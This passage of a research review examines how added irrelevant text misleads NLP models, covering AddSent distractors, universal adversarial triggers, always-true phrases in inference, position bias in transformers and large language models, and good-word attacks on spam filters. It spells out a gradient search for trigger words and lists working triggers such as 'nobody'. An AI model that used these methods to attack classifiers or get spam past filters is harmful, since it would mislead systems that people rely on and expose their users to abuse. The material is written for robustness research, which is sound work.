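A system trained with the distractor in one fixed place learns to ignore that place much better than it learns to recognise distractors. One trained on ordinary AddSent distractors, which always come last in the paragraph, scored 59.0% when the test paragraphs had them in random places. In 77% of its errors on those paragraphs, it took its answer from the distractor. Using new fake answers in the distractors did less harm, lowering this system's score with distractors at the start of the paragraph from 52.0% to 46.9%.

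The results for the third and sixth sentences fit Wang and Bansal's explanation. A bidirectional network can count sentences from the front and from the back, so it learns how often distractors appeared at each position, counted from either end. Many SQuAD paragraphs have only about five sentences, so a distractor placed sixth is often the last sentence. Training with distractors in that position therefore protects the model against distractors at the end of a paragraph much better than against those at the start. When distractors are placed at random, the network has no such pattern to learn.

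The system still scored lower under AddSent (77.0%) than on unaltered paragraphs (83.5%) after training on randomly placed distractors with varied fake answers. Adding features that marked synonyms and antonyms raised the AddSent score to 78.9%. Without distractors in training, the same features had raised it only from 42.5% to 44.6%.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found signs of a similar shortcut after much less training. After fine-tuning on 400 examples with distractors, BiDAF recovered about 60% of its lost F1 but got worse on ordinary questions. They suspect that the model relied on the distractor always being at the end of the passage.

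The same doubt applies to the pooled classifiers that Maini and colleagues trained on lengthened reviews. Each was trained with Wikipedia text in only one arrangement, so it may have resisted that text partly because it had learned to ignore the ends of the input. Testing each classifier with the text moved elsewhere would show how much this contributed.

### Always-true statements in inference

Natural language inference is a classification task with two inputs, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. AddSent does not transfer easily to this task because adding a claim to the hypothesis would usually change the correct label.

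Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, got around this with statements that are true whatever else is the case. In logic, joining such a statement to either input leaves the relation between them intact:

```
if p entails h, then (p and TRUE) entails h
                 and  p entails (h and TRUE)
```

"Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference" describes three tests that add statements that are always true to sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The phrases target weaknesses found in the errors of the strongest single system, but they are the same for every input. Guessing at random among the three labels would give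 33% accuracy.

| System | Ordinary pairs | Word overlap | Negation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTMs | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| Stacked BiLSTMs with gated attention | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% |
| BiLSTM with mean-pooling and attention | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| BiLSTM with max-pooling | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Simple BiLSTM baseline | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% |

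Max-pooling had worked well with hundreds of Wikipedia words, but here a four-word phrase lowered its score by 20 points. Pairs wrongly labeled "neutral" made up 34.7% of the max-pooled system's errors before the change and 86.3% with the phrase in the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues conclude that these systems treat shared vocabulary as a sign of entailment, and the extra words reduce the overlap. In the negation test, the word "not" also moved predictions toward "neutral", rather than toward "contradiction" as might have been expected.

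With the phrases added, annotators agreed with the original label on 91% of the word-overlap examples and 85% of the length examples, roughly as often as on ordinary pairs.

Repeating a distractor can do less harm than adding it once. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis for XLNet, a transformer. One copy lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but with more copies it recovered almost completely. Five copies in the premise lowered accuracy by about two points. If the added text did harm by diluting attention, more copies should have lowered accuracy further.

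Liu and colleagues trained an inference system called ESIM on 100 extra examples from the word-overlap or negation test. It recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy without getting worse on ordinary pairs, which suggests that it had failed because its original training data contained nothing like these phrases. But what a network learns from such examples can be very narrow. Naik and colleagues retrained the simple BiLSTM after adding a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" inserted. It then scored 68.9% on the test that used that phrase, but only 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red".

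### Universal triggers

Both AddSent and AddAny build new text for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences that mislead a model on almost any input. To find one, they placed a dummy sequence such as "the the the" before a batch of inputs and calculated the loss L for the label they wanted the model to give. They then replaced the dummy words, using the gradient to estimate which replacement would lower that loss most:

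```
best new word = the w with the lowest value of (e_w − e_old) · ∂L/∂e_old
```

e_old is the vector of the current word, e_w is the vector of a candidate, and the gradient is averaged over the batch. This approximation ranks the whole vocabulary without running the model once per word. The search repeats until the sequence stops improving.

One of the models Wallace and colleagues attacked was a BiLSTM that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They searched for a trigger, a word or phrase that would mislead the model when placed before a sentence. They excluded words with an obvious sentiment, since putting "amazing" before a bad review would prove little. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

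In inference, one word was enough. They put it before the hypothesis, and these are the accuracies on pairs whose correct label was "entailment":

| Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with contextual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "sad" | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| "championship" | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.8% |

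The search used only the first two models, so the failure of the third shows that a trigger can work on a model its author has never examined. The trigger words also reflect patterns in the training data, where "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with the label "contradiction". Wallace and colleagues could skip the search and pick words with strong associations instead. One such word, "tv", reduced the second model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.5% on its own. Triggers rarely turned other labels into "entailment", probably because a fixed word can't increase the overlap between a particular premise and hypothesis.

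They also built triggers for SQuAD that contained a chosen answer. With the trigger at the start of the paragraph, BiDAF answered "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. When they cut each question down to its first word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time, so BiDAF's choice depended largely on finding an answer of the right type. They had optimised the triggers for the start of the paragraph, but position mattered less than one might expect. The trigger for "why" questions worked 31.6% of the time at the start and 37.4% of the time at the end.

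### Triggers that change the correct label

"Nobody" is a questionable example of irrelevant added text. Putting it in front of the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" arguably reverses the claim, so a model that switches from "entailment" to "contradiction" may be right. In their main experiments, Wallace and colleagues did not check whether people would keep the original label.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tested how much this matters in fact checking, where a model classifies evidence as supporting or refuting a claim. They ran the trigger search on RoBERTa, a transformer, first without restriction and then with a second model that penalised words that changed the claim's meaning. F1 here measures how many labels are right, from 0 to 1.

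| Claims with one added word | No trigger | Unrestricted search | Search that preserves meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |
| Supported claims, trigger aimed at "refutes" | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |

Eight of the 18 strongest unrestricted triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nowhere", compared with only one under the restriction. The restriction also removed nearly three quarters of the loss on supported claims, so much of the original effect was probably not a mistake by the classifier. However, the second model's similarity score only roughly approximates human judgment, and it may also have excluded words that don't change the claim's meaning.

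The objection is weaker for other triggers. "Championship" doesn't negate anything, although one could argue that a hypothesis that mentions a championship no longer follows from the premise and should be "neutral". "Zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion of a film. The objection is weakest for AddSent, because Jia and Liang screened its sentences for contradictions and tested them on people.

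### Distractors and random text compared

Attacks vary widely in how much the attacker must know. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attacks, which use a network's weights and gradients, from black-box attacks, which only submit inputs and observe outputs. An attacker can add random text without either kind of access.

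| Added text | How it is chosen | What the attacker must know | Where it stands | Weakness it exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | At random | Nothing | One end or both; both ends are worst for a plain BiLSTM | Lost signal |
| AddSent | Written to resemble one question | The question and its answer; also the system's answers, except in AddOneSent | End; other places work about as well | False evidence |
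| AddAny | Search for one input and one system | The system's probabilities over many queries | End | False evidence, mostly specific to one system |
| Always-true statements | One fixed phrase, based on past errors | Typical errors of such systems | End of premise or hypothesis | Reliance on shared words |
| Universal triggers | Gradient search over many inputs | Weights of the target or a similar model; nothing to reuse a known trigger | Start; some also work at the end | Words tied to a label or type of answer |

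AddSent requires an attacker to know the question, but someone who edits a web page to mislead a question-answering system doesn't know what users will ask. A classifier with a single task, such as detecting sentiment or spam, always answers the same question, so an attacker can guess it.

The errors differ too. In the both-ends setting, the plain BiLSTM had lost the original text and could only guess. The reading-comprehension systems gave a specific wrong answer taken from the added sentence. Position therefore matters much less for a distractor. Before retraining, the system that Wang and Bansal used scored 42.5% with the distractor at the end, 41.5% at the start and 40.5% at random places.

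Attention handles random words well because they rarely match its query. But in reading comprehension, the question determines what counts as a match, and AddSent builds its distractor sentence from the question. It also replaces words in the question with words that have nearby GloVe vectors. BiDAF takes GloVe vectors as input, so "NBC" and "ABC" have similar representations before the network does any processing.

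A calculation with invented scores shows the difference. Suppose a paragraph has 240 words. The ten words in the sentence with the answer each score 5 and the rest score 0, so the answer sentence gets 87% of the attention. The table gives its share after someone adds either 480 random words that each score 0 or a ten-word distractor whose words each score 5.5, slightly more than those in the real answer because the distractor follows the question's wording more closely.

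| Added text | Share of the answer sentence | Share if all scores double |
|---|---|---|
| 480 random words | 68% | 99.7% |
| Ten-word distractor | 36% | 27% |

Doubling the scores, which makes attention more selective, nearly eliminates the effect of the random words but makes the distractor's effect worse. To resist the distractor, a network has to give more weight to the one or two words that differ from the question than to all the words that match it. Networks rarely learn to do this from ordinary SQuAD training because, as Wang and Bansal point out, most answers in SQuAD are in sentences that resemble the question, so a system that picks the closest match is usually right.

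## Irrelevant text in transformers and large language models

Distractors mislead both transformers and recurrent networks, but this doesn't show whether transformers also favour some positions over others. Maini and colleagues wrote that transformers "do not suffer from vanishing gradients and positional biases" of the kind that pooling reduces in LSTMs.

Transformers do not always lose the middle of an input. Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT tend to favour the start of a text, and they ignore everything past a fixed length. Many language models do worst when the relevant text is in the middle, although the difference is only a few percentage points in the largest recent models.

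### The evidence behind the claim

Pooling hardly changed the accuracy of pretrained transformers on IMDb, but this is weak evidence about whether they have a positional bias, because the reviews had no added text. The plain BiLSTM also nearly matched the pooled versions on ordinary reviews when it had enough training examples, and its bias against the middle of the input became obvious only when Wikipedia sentences surrounded the reviews.

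The same test would have been awkward to run on the transformers of 2020. XLNet ran out of memory on texts of about 4,000 words, even when a 32-gigabyte GPU processed them one at a time. BERT and RoBERTa avoid this problem by accepting at most 512 tokens, which is too few for an average IMDb review lengthened to 720 words.

### Text past the input limit

When a text is too long, software usually keeps the beginning and drops the rest, so nothing after the cut can affect the label. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured the harm from this truncation in Laya, a public classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and is built on the encoder ModernBERT. Laya's 512-token limit also covers the question and the options, which leaves 485 tokens, or roughly 350 to 400 words, for the text in a simple sentiment task. ModernBERT can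 handle 8,192 tokens, so the limit is a setting that users can change.

Khan and T placed short labeled texts at known positions in documents of 1,800 tokens and filled the rest with unrelated sentences. When the labeled text was past Laya's input limit, Laya got 26.4% of the answers right. Guessing would give 27.0%, and always choosing the most common label would give 35.6%. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had received the relevant text. The software flags any input it shortens, even when only irrelevant text was lost. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because none of the 1,221 short texts set aside for testing reached the limit.

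How much of a lengthened IMDb review remains depends on how the software shortens the text. Khan and T estimate about 1.3 tokens per English word, so a 240-word review has about 312 tokens and 480 words of Wikipedia have about 624. BERT's limit leaves 510 tokens for the text after two special markers. The table shows how many review tokens remain if the software keeps either the first 510 tokens or the first and last 255.

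| Placement of the Wikipedia text | Start only | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
| After the review | 312 of 312 | 255 of 312 |
| Before the review | 0 | 255 of 312 |
| Half on each side | 198 of 312 | 0 |
| Inserted in the middle of the review | 156 of 312 | 312 of 312 |

Truncation that keeps both ends of the input protects the review when irrelevant text is added at only one end, but removes the whole review when irrelevant text is added at both ends. The plain BiLSTM had the same weakness, but here truncation causes it before the network receives the input, so training alone cannot fix it.

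### Encoders and the start of a text

Laya also did badly with text inside the limit. It got 60.5% right when the labeled text came first in the document, but only 38.4% when 100 tokens of office notices preceded it. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens therefore added only 6.2 points overall.

Khan and T then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of short and long documents. On text inside the limit, it beat a version fine-tuned only on short texts by 27.6 points. The unrelated sentences in that test were office notices, like those in the training documents. The gain fell to 13.2 points with encyclopaedia sentences and disappeared with texts from the other tasks. The model had apparently learned to ignore office notices better than other padding. All the documents were artificial, and a language model had supplied the labels, so the accuracies may not hold for real documents.

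A similar bias appears in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search or comparison. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted Latin placeholder text into documents and measured how similar the new vector was to the old one. These are the similarities when the placeholder text equalled 20% of the document, grouped by how the model represents word positions:

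| Position method | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary encoding | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi, a penalty for distance | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Models of this kind usually get their vector by mean- or max-pooling. Pooling treats all positions alike, but the hidden states it combines may already reflect a bias, so pooling is not enough here, although it worked for the BiLSTM.

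Truncation could explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues cut overlong documents from the end, so placeholder text at the start pushed out some of the original text, while placeholder text at the end could itself be cut. They also measured changes in vectors, and a changed vector doesn't always change the label. But *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists earlier findings that also show a bias toward the start in name recognition, part-of-speech tagging and question answering.

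### Irrelevant additions to classifier inputs

Most tests of irrelevant text on fine-tuned encoders use short additions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language software one ability at a time. One of its tests adds random links or user names to tweets about airlines, which should leave the sentiment unchanged. The test is scored by flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes after the addition, whether or not the first label was right. CheckList counts a change only if the probability also moves by more than 0.1.

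The flip rate was 7.4% for RoBERTa and 11.4% for BERT, compared with 9.6%, 13.4% and 24.8% for commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Swapping two neighbouring letters flipped fewer of the transformers' predictions, 3.8% for RoBERTa and 5.2% for BERT. Both models had learned to classify sentiment from film reviews, and might have ignored links more reliably after training on tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to SQuAD paragraphs, which changed 9.8% of a large BERT model's answers, far less damage than AddSent's distractors caused.

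*On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms* (2022) compared a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on inputs with extra punctuation and common words such as "the". A few additions did little harm to any of the models, but larger numbers lowered accuracy significantly, even for BERT.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested recurrent models and transformers on the same altered inputs. In one task, the models judged a restaurant review's sentiment toward a single aspect, such as the food, after the researchers added clauses about other aspects. In another, they answered SQuAD questions after the researchers either added a distractor to the paragraph or moved the answer to a different place. Scores are accuracy for the restaurant reviews and F1 for SQuAD.

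| Change to the input | Model | Design | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses about other aspects | LSTM | Recurrent | 84.4% | 44.6% |
| Clauses about other aspects | ATAE-LSTM | Recurrent with attention | 85.6% | 44.4% |
| Clauses about other aspects | BERT-base | Transformer | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Clauses about other aspects | BERT with the aspect as input | Transformer | 90.3% | 81.6% |
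| Distractor | BiDAF | Recurrent with attention | 77.5% | 26.1% |
| Distractor | BERT | Transformer | 87.1% | 32.5% |
| Answer moved | BiDAF | Recurrent with attention | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| Answer moved | BERT | Transformer | 87.7% | 87.3% |

On the restaurant reviews, BERT did much better when it received the aspect as well as the review. The plain LSTM and BERT-base probably received only the review, so their input would not have specified which of several opinions to report. ATAE-LSTM also received the aspect, but its score fell as much as the plain LSTM's. Another recurrent model, TD-LSTM, still scored 81.4% after the change. Its two LSTMs finish at the aspect word instead of at the ends of the text, so the relevant opinion is usually close to where they produce their output.

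The distractors lowered BERT's score by 55 points and BiDAF's by 51, so replacing recurrence with a pretrained transformer raised the score without making the model more resistant to distractors. Moving the answer made almost no difference to either model's score, which is good evidence against a strong positional bias in passages as short as SQuAD's.

Larger size or better pretraining seems to help transformers handle irrelevant sentences in natural language inference. When Gui and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to MultiNLI pairs, accuracy fell by 29 points for BERT-base but only 11 for ALBERT-xxlarge, the most resistant of the eight transformers they tested.

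### "Lost in the middle"

Large language models can take in much longer texts than BERT. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues tested how well these models use long inputs by giving them a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

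Vicuna-7B, a small model from the same period, has a similar curve. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, measured its accuracy with the answer at five positions among 20 documents:

| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 63.5% |

The curve resembles the plain BiLSTM's bias toward both ends but is much shallower. Vicuna still answered about half the questions correctly when the relevant text was in the middle of the input, where the plain BiLSTM had learned nothing measurable.

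Also in 2023, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, by Freda Shi and colleagues, showed that adding an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic word problems sharply reduced the accuracy of the language models of the time.

### Position in recent language models

Li and colleagues repeated the document test on eight recent models, using 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. They also tested multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification because the model has to pick one of four labels. They placed the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points:

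| Model | Documents, English | Documents, four-language average | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The multiple-choice figures are averages over four styles of prompt. Most models still did best with the answer document at the start or end, but in English the larger ones lost only two or three points when it was elsewhere. Some of that loss is probably chance. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and because the gap is measured between the best and worst of five positions, even a model with no position bias would usually show one.

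The gaps shrank further when models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues call such models "nearly immune" to position bias, but without long reasoning even a large model could be unreliable. GPT-5.2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Chinese varied by 20.8 points depending on the position of the correct option, compared with 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V4.

Models don't always do worst in the middle of an input. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, they did worst there when they had to find a word or a paragraph, but most did best there when they had to choose a missing sentence, possibly because opening and closing sentences are alike and easy to confuse. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the start and others the end, and that the bias also shifts with the length of the input.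 It cites work that found the bias has little effect in practical search settings, where distracting passages also do more harm at the favoured positions.

### Length and distraction in reasoning

Added text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can find the original text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five language models on mathematics, question answering and programming. As inputs grew longer, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, although the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs were within the models' stated length limits. The drop was similar when the relevant information came directly before the question, so its position can't explain the loss. Performance improved when the models were prompted to repeat that information before solving the problem, which in effect turns a long task into a short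 one.

A lower score on a padded input may therefore come from the input's length as well as its content, as it may with recurrent classifiers that use length as a cue.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) studies how reasoning models fail with distractors and varies the content of the added text. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, presents each problem alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a misleading passage written for that type of task. The problems come from eleven datasets, including competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. Comparing results across the three additions can distinguish harm caused by clutter alone from harm caused by a convincing distractor.

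Extended reasoning can help a model choose between competing passages. Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode on. In 38% of these cases, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had not picked out the most relevant one. Because the sample includes only questions where reasoning helped, it can't be used to estimate how often a good distractor still misleads a reasoning model.

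### How the causal mask favours both ends

The causal mask hides later tokens from earlier ones, so the first token is available to every later token and the last only to itself. Over several layers, this gives the early tokens many more routes to the output.

A four-token example shows the effect. Suppose each token attends equally to the tokens available to it, and the output comes from the last token. The table gives each original token's share of that output.

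| Network | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

A residual connection adds a token's previous vector to each layer's output, and in the last row the two have equal weight. The last token then regains a large share because the connection carries its own vector forward directly, so the middle tokens have the lowest shares.

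*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this pattern for deep causal transformers and concludes that it exists before any training. In its experiments, the dip even deepened relative to the end during the first 100 training steps. But those steps are a tiny part of a language model's training, and the small gaps in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that full training can largely compensate for the dip.

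Another proposed cause of position bias is the attention sink, an early token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists this explanation alongside work that traces the bias to the first few layers.

### Position encodings and training data

Without information about position, attention would ignore word order apart from what the mask reveals. Some encodings also make distant tokens count for less. ALiBi does this openly by subtracting a penalty from the attention score:

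```
score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d − m · |i − j|
```

Here qᵢ is the query vector of token i, kⱼ is the vector of token j that the query is compared with, d is the length of each vector, and m sets the size of the penalty. With m = 0.01, a distance of 240 tokens multiplies the weight by e^−2.4, or about 9%, before softmax rescales the weights. A forget gate of 0.99 also leaves about 9% of a stored value after 240 steps. But a distant token in a transformer can overcome the penalty if its content matches the query well enough, while an LSTM can't look back at a word it has forgotten.

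Rotary encoding, which rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its position, also tends to favour nearby tokens. Ma and colleagues tested its role by shrinking the rotation between neighbouring positions in the documents. In a Vicuna model they had fine-tuned to remove the dip, this evened out a remaining bias toward the end. In the original model it made the dip deeper, so distance can't be the only cause there.

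Training data can teach a model to prefer certain positions as well. Suppose a model learns to find the one document that contains an answer. Ma and colleagues show that the best possible reader then judges document j by:

```
log r(j) = log π(j) + log [ F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ) ] + constant
```

r(j) is the probability that document j holds the answer, and π(j) is how often the answer was at position j in training. The fraction compares how likely the text xⱼ is as an answer document with how likely it is as an irrelevant document at position j. Search engines put the most convincing irrelevant documents near the top. A model trained on their results therefore learns to give promising documents a lower probability when they come early, even if the answer is equally likely to be at any position.

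In an experiment that supports this, Vicuna fine-tuned on documents in search order had 53.3% accuracy when the answer came first and 67.5% when it came last. When it was fine-tuned on shuffled documents instead, its accuracy was 62.2% and 65.3%, respectively.

Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so their bias toward the start needs another explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest truncation during training, because a model gets more training on early positions than on late ones if the software always cuts long texts at the end. Writers also tend to put the main point first, especially in news. The bias remained when Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a document, so sentence order in the test documents can't be the whole cause. However, they did not train a model without truncation to test their explanation.

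### Why recent models can look almost unbiased

Ma and colleagues describe the score that an attention head gives a document as the sum of a content term and a position term. Suppose there are 20 documents and the first and last get a bonus of 2 for their position. The answer document also gets a score for its content, and the irrelevant ones get zero. With these invented numbers, softmax gives the answer document the following share of the attention:

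| Content score of the answer document | Share if it comes first | Share if it is in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 63% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The bonus is the same in both rows, but it hardly matters once the model recognises the answer clearly. A model may therefore look unbiased on easy questions but still favour certain positions when the relevant text is hard to recognise. A distractor has the same effect as a harder question, because its high content score reduces the original text's lead.

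### How far the 2020 claim holds

Maini and colleagues were right that the main cause of the plain BiLSTM's failure, the long chain of hidden states between the middle of a text and the label, is absent in transformers. But position still affects transformers through the attention mask, the positional encoding and the training data, and input limits can remove the original text altogether. The claim is closest to the truth for large recent language models and for short passages that fit within the limit.

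None of these studies repeats the Wikipedia training experiment with a transformer. The closest is Khan and T's fine-tuned Laya. Its training set included only 761 long documents, with the relevant text at random positions, yet it got 68% right on text inside the limit, where guessing would give 27%. The plain BiLSTM was still at chance after training on 20,000 lengthened reviews. Laya's pretrained encoder gave it a large advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. A fairer test would be to train ModernBERT on the same lengthened reviews, with a limit high enough to hold them, and compare its accuracy at each placement.

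## Spam filters and words borrowed from legitimate mail

Spam filtering is the oldest deployed case of added text misleading a classifier. Many spam filters of the early 2000s ignored word order, so the effect of the extra text depended on which words it contained, not where the spammer put it. In Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, but adding a few dozen well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam through.

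### Adding up word weights

The most popular filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes. The filter estimates from labeled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. It then treats the words of a new message as independent pieces of evidence, which lets it add them up:

```
score = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ]
        + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]
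```

The filter scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative weights. The filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold.

This example uses invented frequencies. Spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero. The threshold is 3, meaning the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam are above about 20 to 1. The first three words make up the spam, and the last two are added text.

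| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 2% | 0.1% | +3.0 |
| "claim" | 3% | 0.6% | +1.6 |
| "today" | 6% | 5% | +0.2 |
| "agenda" | 0.2% | 0.8% | −1.4 |
| "minutes" | 0.5% | 2% | −1.4 |

The spam scores 4.8, so the filter blocks it. Adding "agenda" lowers the score to 3.4, which is still high enough to block. Adding "minutes" as well lowers it to 2.0, so the message gets through, and the recipient can still read the offer of a prize.

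The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so the two words would have the same effect wherever the spammer put them, including the middle of the message. Words with a weight of zero leave the sum unchanged however many the spammer adds, so neutral text can't dilute the message as it does under mean-pooling, or hide it as it does in a plain BiLSTM. But the filter counts every word with a negative weight as evidence that the message is legitimate, even in a list of unrelated words.

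### Good words against two filters

Lowd and Meek trained two experimental filters, one using naive Bayes and one using maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. A maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but training sets all the weights jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter when both were set to block 10% of the mail labeled legitimate.

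Lowd and Meek distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses which words will help, from active attacks, in which the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The last two columns give the number of added words needed to do this.

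| Added words | Test messages sent | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | None | Raise the score | Raise the score |
| Common English words | None | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | None | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

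The ranges come from four collections of English text. Most of the figures for common words are extrapolations, because they exceed the length of the word list.

Well-chosen words do the same job as the distractors in reading comprehension, but a spammer can reuse one list on many messages.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter but easier to defeat once the spammer could test messages against it. Its weights were more extreme, with a minimum of −0.63 compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a few added words could change a message's score much more. In a simulated attack with up to 100 added words per message, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Retraining on the altered messages reversed almost all of this loss.

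So much testing is more worthwhile when more people share the filter. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Their filters were the same for all users. Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filtering, had argued in 2002 that a personal filter would be much harder to fool, because the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail are the names of the user's friends and terms from their work, which a spammer doesn't know.

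### The dispute over random words

Filter vendors disagreed about whether adding random or legitimate-looking words to spam could defeat Bayesian filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, points out that their opinions tended to follow their commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that the added words worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that they had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, since he worked on POPFile, another Bayesian filter. In 2004, he tested adding random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

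The same year, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got mixed results with two other filters. They added either random dictionary words or common English words to one short spam message, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. CRM114 caught every variant. Common words raised its spam scores, perhaps because they formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", let many variants through as legitimate.

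SpamBayes users and developers discussed this result in a mailing-list thread, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Epler (2004) looked up common English words in his own filter's records and found that some were strong evidence of spam, while few were more than slight evidence of legitimate mail. Meyer (2004) repeated the test with common words. He trained SpamBayes first on public mail collections like those in the paper and then on his own mail. The table gives the number of variants, out of 1,000, that SpamBayes labeled legitimate.

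| Words added | Wittel and Wu, random words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, own mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

Meyer's own filter labeled 827 of the variants with 400 added words "unsure", but it never labeled any variant legitimate. Critics of the paper had objected that the test message lacked most of the header information that filters normally use. But both of Meyer's runs used the same message, so the difference between their results must have come from the training mail. One possible reason is that the public spam and the public legitimate mail came largely from different collections. Ordinary words might then get negative weights just because they are more common in one collection than in the other.

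When Wittel and Wu added 100 random words or 50 common ones to spam, SpamBayes classified nearly all of the variants as "unsure". Graham-Cumming's review overstates this result by saying that those additions were enough to defeat the filter.

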